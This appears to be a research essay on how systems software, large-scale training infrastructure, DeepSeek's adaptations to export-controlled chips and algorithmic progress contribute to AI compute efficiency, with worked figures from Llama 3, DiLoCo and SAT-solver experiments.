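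*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls vLLM the most widely adopted open-source system for serving language models. An automatically compiled survey is weak evidence for a ranking, but the idea clearly spread well beyond one laboratory. Kwon and colleagues used a technique that operating system designers had worked out decades earlier, so AI depends on operating systems research for ideas as well as products.

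### What the language and compiler contribute

FlashAttention's tiling also appears in Chen's lecture, in a matrix multiplication that ran 53,292 times faster after optimization. The experiment comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* by Charles Leiserson and colleagues. Slides from Leiserson's earlier lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), show why some stages of the optimization helped so much.

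Plain Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes every step before carrying it out. Moving to C removes that overhead, and most of the early gains after that come from using memory better. The program's three nested loops can go in any of six orders. All six do the same arithmetic, but the fastest takes 178 seconds and the slowest 3,057. The processor fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, or eight numbers, and C stores a matrix row by row. A loop that moves along a row uses all eight, while one that moves down a column uses only one before jumping 4,096 places ahead.

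Cutting the matrices into blocks reduces memory accesses further. Computing one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries, takes 16.8 million accesses, while computing a 64-by-64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes 528,384. Blocking also makes the code more complex. A plain matrix multiplication is about ten lines of code, while ATLAS, a tuned library, has more than 130,000, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019).

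AI researchers can keep writing Python, even though it is slow, because PyTorch uses it only to start kernels. One line of Python can start a kernel that may do billions of operations, so the time Python takes to run the line hardly matters. PyTorch also works out the backward calculation by automatic differentiation. Suppose a model predicts wx and the correct answer is t, so the squared error is (wx − t)². PyTorch records the steps a = wx, b = a − t and c = b². It has a rule for the slope of each step, which gives x, 1 and 2b. Multiplying these from the last step to the first shows that the error changes at a rate of 2bx per unit of w. The same procedure works for a network with billions of weights, and researchers don't have to derive new formulas whenever they change a design. This saves researchers time, which isn't captured by measuring the share of a chip's peak speed that a program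 reaches.

A compiler can merge neighbouring operations in attention into one kernel, but during training it would ordinarily still have to save the table of attention scores for the backward calculation. Dao and colleagues had to work out by hand that recomputing the table was faster, and then write the kernel in CUDA. They listed this manual work as a limitation, because every variant of attention needed new low-level code that might not work well on the next chip. They called for a compiler that could generate such code from a high-level description.

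Triton, a language and compiler that Philippe Tillet, H. T. Kung and David Cox introduced in 2019, automates some of the work of writing GPU kernels. Programmers write instructions for a whole tile of data instead of for a single thread, as they would in CUDA, and the compiler divides the tile among threads and manages much of the data movement. PyTorch's compiler now writes many of its GPU kernels in Triton. But to get the last few percent of performance on Blackwell, Stashuk and colleagues used TLX, an extension that gives programmers back control of on-chip storage and timing. Others are trying to automate this expert work, and *CAKE* (2026) pairs a compiler with AI agents to do so.

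### How much is left to gain

In the forward pass of attention, these gains have nearly run out on the B200. But each new generation of chips makes room for more, because some parts of the chip improve faster than others and kernels tuned for the previous generation no longer fit well. Much of the work on FlashAttention since 2022 has gone into bringing attention closer to the theoretical speed of new chips. Systems software therefore complements hardware. It determines how much of a new chip's performance developers can use, but it can't sustain AI progress for long if chips stop improving.

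FlashAttention's one-off speedup of 1.7 times over Megatron-LM still equals about 16 months of improvement in chip performance per dollar, at the rate of 1.49 times a year that Epoch AI found. That speedup is for a small model, though. In a standard transformer that represents each token with D numbers, the matrix multiplications in attention take about N/(6D) times as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer on a text of N tokens. The ratio is 22% for the GPT-2 in the table above. For a model as wide as GPT-3, where D is 12,288, it is 3% on texts of 2,048 tokens and 178% on texts of 131,072.

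This software therefore made the most difference for long texts. At 131,072 tokens, the table for a single head would need 34 GB. Models that read whole books or work for hours on a programming task would be extremely expensive if their developers had to store such tables. Such models would probably exist in some form even if Dao and colleagues had never written FlashAttention, since Markus Rabe and Charles Staats published in 2021 another way to avoid storing the table.

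### Ideas without a kernel

Systems software may have a larger effect on which ideas researchers pursue. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that engineers keep speeding up familiar calculations, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to explore. Their example is the capsule network, which Hooker also cites. A capsule is a group of neurons that describes the position and orientation of part of an object. A convolutional capsule layer multiplies small matrices at each place in an image, rather than single numbers as an ordinary convolution does, and no library had a fast kernel for that.

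The two researchers tried compilers that generate new kernels automatically. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching could produce a kernel eight times slower than the hand-tuned version. One compiler beat hand-written CUDA code after about 17 minutes, but a full model may need many kernels, and a researcher who changes the design has to wait again. The fastest practical option was to build capsules out of operations that PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

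Barham and Isard also describe how the problem sustains itself. For example, programmers would benefit from referring to the dimensions of a matrix by name instead of by position. This feature is hard to add to a language because existing kernels expect data in a fixed order, and nobody has much reason to write more flexible kernels until languages need them.

Capsule networks might have failed even with better tools, and the tools have improved since 2019. Some inventors can also overcome poor tools, as Albert Gu and Tri Dao did when they wrote a special kernel for Mamba, their recurrent design that suits GPUs. But Dao had led the work on *FlashAttention*, and few inventors of new designs are among the world's best kernel programmers. A design that runs eight times slower than it should for lack of a good kernel needs a compute-equivalent gain of eight just to match the old method in training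 time.

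## Keeping 16,384 chips working on one training run

A good kernel keeps one GPU busy, but a large training run also needs a fast network and software that keeps the run going when a chip fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes such a run in detail. The largest model in the paper, Llama 3 405B, has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Each GPU achieved about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, so the training would take all 16,384 about 67 days.

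Clusters are now much larger than 16,384 chips. Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) describes growth from clusters of 4,000 GPUs to one of 129,000 in less than two years. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and should eventually have about a million, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports 550,000 GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus 2.

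### Four ways to split the work

The weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so Meta had to divide the model as well as the text among the GPUs. In each training step, the GPUs calculated the gradient (how the error would change with each weight) for a batch of about 16 million tokens. Each step took about six seconds at the speed above.

Tensor parallelism divides a single weight matrix among several GPUs. Suppose a neuron computes the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. One GPU can add up the first two products and another the last two, but they have to exchange these partial sums before the calculation can continue. Meta divided each matrix among the eight GPUs of a server, and these GPUs exchanged partial sums several times in every layer.

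Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. Llama 3's 126 layers made 16 stages of about eight layers each. A stage passes on only 16,384 numbers per token, so this takes little bandwidth. However, the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them. With S stages and m pieces of text going through in turn, the GPUs are idle for this share of the time:

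(S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 texts, the idle share is 15/31, or 48%. Meta reduced it by giving each group of GPUs several short runs of layers from different parts of the model. If each text passes through every group four times, for example, the idle share falls to 15/(15 + 4 × 16), or 19%, but network traffic increases.

Context parallelism splits one long text across GPUs. Meta needed it only late in training, for texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Attention uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the GPUs had to send these to each other. Later tokens need more computation because more tokens come before them. To give 16 groups of GPUs equal work, Meta cut each text into 32 chunks and gave the first and last to one group, the second and second-last to another, and so on.

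Data parallelism gives different texts to different copies of the model. For texts of normal length, each copy occupied 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, so the 16,384 GPUs held 128 copies. The copies had to combine their gradients at every step to keep their weights identical. Meta also split the storage of the weights across the copies, so each GPU had to receive both gradients and weights, about 19 GB per step. That takes 0.4 seconds at the network's full speed of 400 gigabits a second, and much of the transfer can happen while the GPU is calculating.

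Meta matched these methods to the network. It kept tensor parallelism inside each server, where connections are fastest. It ran data parallelism, which tolerates delay best, over the longest links. These included the links between blocks of 3,072 GPUs, where the network had only a seventh of its full capacity.

With 8,192 GPUs, the run reached 43% of the chips' peak speed. With 16,384 it reached 41%, because each copy had half as many texts to fill its pipeline. Doubling the GPUs therefore made training about 1.9 times as fast. Training on long texts lowered the figure to 38%. Nvidia has since lost even less speed when adding chips, keeping 98.2% of the ideal speed-up when it went from 4,096 to 12,288 of its newer GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). Nvidia's software schedules the transfer of weights separately for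 each matrix multiplication, instead of for a whole block of the network, so more of the transfer overlaps with calculation.

### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Every GPU has to finish a step before any can start the next one, so a single failure can stop all 16,384. During 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected.

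| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 78 | 19% |

GPUs and their memory account for 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%. (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 58.7% because it uses a wrong percentage for faulty GPUs.) Automatic systems handled almost all the interruptions, and only three required significant work from staff. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

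It managed this with checkpoints. At intervals, the GPUs save their part of the model to storage, and after a failure they all return to the last saved version. Frequent saving costs time, while infrequent saving means repeating more work. If a save takes c seconds, saves are t seconds apart, failures come every m seconds on average and a restart takes r seconds, the share of time lost is roughly

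c/t + t/(2m) + r/m

The middle term is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two saves. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when t = √(2cm).

The Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 1,296 hours, or once every 3.1 hours on average. If each save took 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be 14 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work would take 7% of the time. At this rate, a single GPU would cause a stop only once in 5.8 years, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. Saving and repeating work would then take 18% of the time, and ten-minute restarts would take another 33%, compared with 5% for restarts in the smaller cluster.

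### Beyond 100,000 chips

Meta's own figures for this scale are worse. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

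They restart only the copy of the model that contains the broken chip, while the other copies carry on with slightly less text per step. When the failed copy returns, it fetches the current weights directly from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero to the step it missed. It then receives the same combined gradient as the other copies, so its weights match theirs again. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. Getting the same gain from hardware would take about 80,000 more GPUs, even if those never failed. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the model, but they tested that on only 256 GPUs.

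The 44% baseline may be unusually bad. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, about 40% fewer per chip than when it trained Llama 3. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training without any new method.

Failure rates seem to depend heavily on how new the hardware is. Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. A year of work reduced this to 11, which is still about three times Llama 3's rate. Meta also keeps a ninth of the chips (8 of every 72) idle as spares.

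Some faults don't stop the run, and these can be harder to find. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers traced this kind of error to seven machines, and some investigations took days.

### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

Even if chips never failed, the need to move data would limit the size of a training run. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a run can be if it has to finish within three months. With that deadline, a larger run needs more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 3n² numbers. If n halves, the arithmetic falls by a factor of eight and the data by only four, so the chip does half as much arithmetic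 per number. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs matrices about 900 entries wide to avoid waiting for its memory. The same problem arises with data that chips send to each other.

Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but they have diminishing returns. A batch averages out the randomness of individual texts, and once the average is accurate, more text adds little. In a common approximation, the progress from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + B/b), where b is the batch size and B depends on how far training has come. Doubling the batch size from B to 2B doubles the calculation but increases the progress from one step by only a third, from half of the possible progress to two-thirds.

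When bandwidth is the bottleneck, extra chips still shorten the run, though by less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that eight times as many chips typically make it four to five times as fast. Latency, the delay before a message arrives or a calculation gets going, sets an absolute limit, because layers have to run in order and so do steps. Their estimate of this limit takes only a few lines:

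- A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in sequence per step, counting the backward calculation. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are.
- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each, that makes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- By a common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, this suits a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Six FLOP per weight and token then gives 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

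Efficiency starts to fall much earlier. On H100s, it drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the lower figure. If training compute grew 5 times a year, runs would reach that figure in a little over two years. A run on one of the largest clusters could get closer than Grok 4 did. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run for three months at the speed per chip that Nvidia reached with its GB300s, it would do about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

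These thresholds are much less firm than they look. Both grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Llama 3 already used 16 million tokens per step and 126 layers, and using those numbers raises both thresholds about 11-fold, provided that such large batches waste little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic assumption about batch size growth raises the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They expect better connections between chips to add at most a factor of about 100. Their calculation also ignores failures, which would lower the thresholds. Money could run out first, since they estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

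At very large scales, networks and chips are therefore complements. But the most promising way past the limit is an algorithm that uses larger batches well, and such an algorithm would partly substitute for both.

### Training across distant sites

Electricity is a more immediate obstacle, because few places can supply enough for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Each building held its own copies of the model, so only data parallelism used the links between buildings, which carried 11.3% of all traffic. Google used a similar arrangement to train Gemini at several sites, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training*.

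This is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. They have far more weights to synchronise for the same amount of calculation, and Li and colleagues found that when a model has enough experts, it is better to place different pipeline stages in different buildings. Tokens also have to travel to the chips that hold the right experts, and the Chinese company DeepSeek designed its models to limit this traffic.

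In all these runs, the copies wait for each other at every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets them wait less often. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, each site trains its own copy for H steps and then reports how far its weights have moved. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the shared set of weights at the start of the round and θ_m is what site m has at the end. The system updates the shared weights with Δ, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result. If H is 100, the sites send a hundredth as much data. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) went further by sending one part of the model at a time, in the background, with each number rounded to 4 bits. It needed 400 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism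 for similar quality.

A slow or broken site could still hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this dependence with a central program that waits briefly, then merges whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. Ordinary data parallelism managed 27%, or 58% if it could continue without the failed chips. The 58% figure is the fairer comparison. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. At Llama 3's rate, the results suggest that ordinary data parallelism would achieve at least 80%.

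The real experiments were far smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In a comparison of quality, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. But one of the larger tests, which trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The loss of quality could be larger at the frontier, although the Google team found that it shrinks as models grow.

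Groups that train over the public internet are also far behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that their largest models used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. A company that can lay its own cables could train at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network could share a single 10-gigawatt training run, using data parallelism between them.

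## How far software made up for weaker chips: DeepSeek

Most companies that train large models buy the best hardware they can get, so it is hard to tell how much worse they would do with slower chips. US export controls created something close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves others much the same. The controls left Chinese companies with chips that exchange data more slowly, and one of these companies, DeepSeek, published detailed accounts of how it coped.

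### What the rules limited

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 GB/s on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, that stayed under the second limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of the H800's links within a server as 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100. The H800 is also slower at high-precision arithmetic, but AI training hardly uses that, and the H800's matrix units match the H100's.

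A year later the government dropped the limit on links and kept the one on arithmetic, which extended the ban to the H800. Companies that already owned H800s could keep using them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, so V3 is good evidence on whether software can make up for slow links, but weaker evidence on the later rules.

### A model built around its chips

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. The table compares it with Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on H100s. The DeepSeek figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Zhao and colleagues, and the Llama 3 GPU-hours come from Meta's model card.

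| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training calculation per token (FLOP) | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,384 H100s |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Attention memory per token | 70 KB | 516 KB |

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which helps when chip time is short. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 257 experts. One of them processes every token. The model scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores.

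Some experts receive too many tokens, so the chips that hold the others have to wait. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training error, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustment to each expert's score that the model uses only to pick the top 8 experts. After every training step, the program lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

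Network traffic was a bigger problem. In DeepSeek's cluster, sending tokens to experts on other machines and collecting the results took about as long as the calculation, so a chip that did one after the other would have been calculating only about half the time.

DeepSeek reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for data partly through DualPipe, a schedule for pipeline parallelism. DualPipe feeds texts in from both ends of the pipeline, which lets a GPU pair the forward calculation for one group of texts with the backward calculation for another. While data for one group is on the network, the GPU works on the other. DualPipe requires a second copy of the weights in memory, and communication also ties up 20 of the 132 processor groups on each GPU. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because that method needs faster links than the H800 has.

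DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each H800 GPU can send 50 GB/s to other machines, a quarter of what it can send to GPUs in the same machine. DeepSeek spread the model's 256 experts over eight machines and let each token use experts on at most four of them. A token that uses three experts on the same machine crosses the slower network once, and the faster links within that machine then pass it on. Each token therefore makes at most four crossings, compared with up to eight if its eight experts were all on different machines.

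Using 8-bit numbers eases shortages of memory and arithmetic speed, because they take up half the space of 16-bit numbers and matrix units can process them up to twice as fast. But 8 bits allow only 256 values, so the program has to scale its numbers to fit that range. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single huge entry pushes many of the others to zero, so DeepSeek used a separate scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights and each group of 128 numbers passed between layers.

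A second problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the running total to the chip's ordinary cores after every 128 products and added it up there at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the level reached with 16-bit numbers.

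The last technique, compressed attention memory, helps mainly when the model answers users. As with PagedAttention, the problem is the size of the key-value cache. DeepSeek-V3 computes a short list of numbers c from each token's internal representation h, and can rebuild the token's keys k and values v from it:

c = W₁h

k = W₂c

v = W₃c

It stores only c and a few numbers that encode the token's position, for a total of 576 numbers per layer. Ordinary attention with the same number of heads would store 32,768. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 9 GB, compared with 68 GB for Llama 3 405B. The export rules had not reduced the H800's memory, so this technique would have been just as useful on an H100.

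### How much the software recovered

Each H800 sustained about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the V3 run, while Meta got about 4 × 10¹⁴ from each H100. By this measure, software made up for almost all of the lost link speed. The comparison favors DeepSeek somewhat, because Meta used 16-bit arithmetic and eight times as many chips. With 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek's chips could in theory have run up to twice as fast, so heavy traffic over slow links probably still slowed its training.

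DeepSeek-V3 was trained on a similar amount of text to Llama 3, but needed about a tenth of the arithmetic per token and about an eleventh of the GPU-hours. Nearly all of the reduction in GPU-hours therefore came from doing less arithmetic, and a company with unrestricted chips can reduce arithmetic in the same way.

The widely quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also omits salaries and data collection. The test runs were substantial. In one trial of 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion weights on roughly a trillion tokens. Training that model twice, once with 8-bit numbers and once with higher-precision numbers for comparison, would take about 8% as much calculation as the final run.

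The result was good but not at the frontier. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*

Software did not increase the number of chips DeepSeek could get. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

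### From Nvidia to Huawei

After V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026. It has also been trying to switch to Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, with more success in running models than in training them.

In January 2026 The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on insiders, that DeepSeek had tried Huawei and other Chinese chips for its next flagship model, found the results inadequate, and allegedly switched to smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. In June a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a V4 model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from its main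 body of text, took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours for V3, although reasoning models need much more of it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, concluded that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

DeepSeek's rival Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, seems to have got further than DeepSeek with Ascend chips. It trained its 744-billion-weight model GLM-5 entirely on them, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites unnamed industry sources who say DeepSeek plans to do the same with V5.

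Software is a large part of the difficulty, because most existing kernels are written for Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek and Huawei have built programming tools for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, but these have not displaced CUDA, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950s. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, repeats DeepSeek's statement that its speed and cost on these chips are among the best in the world.

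That is plausible for inference. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, while training depends mostly on arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of almost 4 terabytes a second, both higher than the H100's, but it does only about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, half the H100's rate. These specifications come from Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, which also carries an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 of the chips to serve its users.

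### The lag behind closed models

DeepSeek and most of its Chinese rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, people often treat how far they lag behind the best closed models as a measure of what the export controls achieved.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least as high 93 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

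The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested earlier open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

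*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag in ordinary use.

### Why the lag is a poor measure of what chips are worth

Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's method, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Something other than export controls must explain that lag, such as talent, priorities or how much a company will spend on a model it gives away.

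Chinese developers also benefit indirectly from American chips through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of the results of that model's training without paying for it. Thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the performance of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, but explained nowhere near all of it. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind also thought that distillation alone could not explain K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that within a week of K3's release, the White House had stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese firms and hinted at sanctions.

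Published research helps both Chinese and American companies. The transformer and much of the early work on mixtures of experts came from Google, and DeepSeek has released many of its own methods and kernels. When American companies adopt these, they get the same efficiency gains on far more chips. Published software can therefore help companies with fewer chips stay close to the leaders, but it can't easily help them catch up.

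It is also unclear how many chips Chinese companies have. They own stockpiles from before the bans, some have allegedly used smuggled chips, and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out that they can easily rent GPUs abroad. If these sources are large, a short lag mostly shows that the controls have not cut off access to chips, and it is weak evidence of how well software replaces hardware.

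A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 10 to 250 a year. At those rates, three months of progress correspond to a factor of 1.8 to 4, and six months to a factor of 3 to 16.

### Did the controls fail?

People who think so can point to both DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek got nearly as much work out of each restricted chip as Meta got out of an unrestricted one. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. Days later Moonshot, with about 300 employees, released K3, which roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Patel then said the team's research had made up for much of its lack of compute. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to write software for Huawei's chips, and that software will remain useful even if the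 controls end.

The opposing view is that a chip shortage limits a company after it has trained its model. A company can put most of its chips into one training run for two months, but it needs more chips for every additional user and every additional experiment. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after K3 appeared because demand exceeded its GPU capacity, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. OpenAI's Dean Ball suggests that Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they can't serve enough users themselves. He also found K3 "very token hungry", and a model that writes more tokens for each answer uses more of Moonshot's limited capacity.

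The effect on experiments is harder to observe. DeepSeek's engineers tested each V3 technique extensively on small models, then combined them all in one full run, because comparing them at full size would have taken too much compute. This approach works for improvements that show up in small models, but it tends to miss those that appear only in larger ones. A company with ten times the chips has the compute to look for those.

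The evidence from V3 favours the first view on the speed of links and the second on the number of chips. At the speed it reached, V3's cluster would need about 20 years to do the calculation for Grok 4. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a conference that the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years was 20% at best, and other leading Chinese researchers there said that their models couldn't keep pace without better hardware. But if the shortage of chips were already a serious constraint, the lag should be growing, and so far it isn't clearly growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's figures for cybersecurity show the lag shrinking.

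## How much of past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Chips and algorithms usually improve together, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed. One way to separate them is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. No computer from the 1990s could run a modern language model, but *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports this experiment in another field of computing, SAT solving.

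### Old solvers on new machines

A SAT solver receives a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false". It must find values that satisfy every condition or prove that none exist. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs. Fichte and colleagues ran six solvers on 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019.

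| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Both teams solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of a team's three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

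Turning this into percentages is harder, because the split depends on which improvement is counted first. The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old machine, and the new solvers solved 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. Replacing the machine first adds 27 problems, and replacing the solvers then adds 111. In the opposite order, the solvers add 41 and the machine adds 97. Hardware therefore gets either 20% or 70% of the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages the two orders and gives hardware 45%. That is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show how much more each improvement added once the other was in place.

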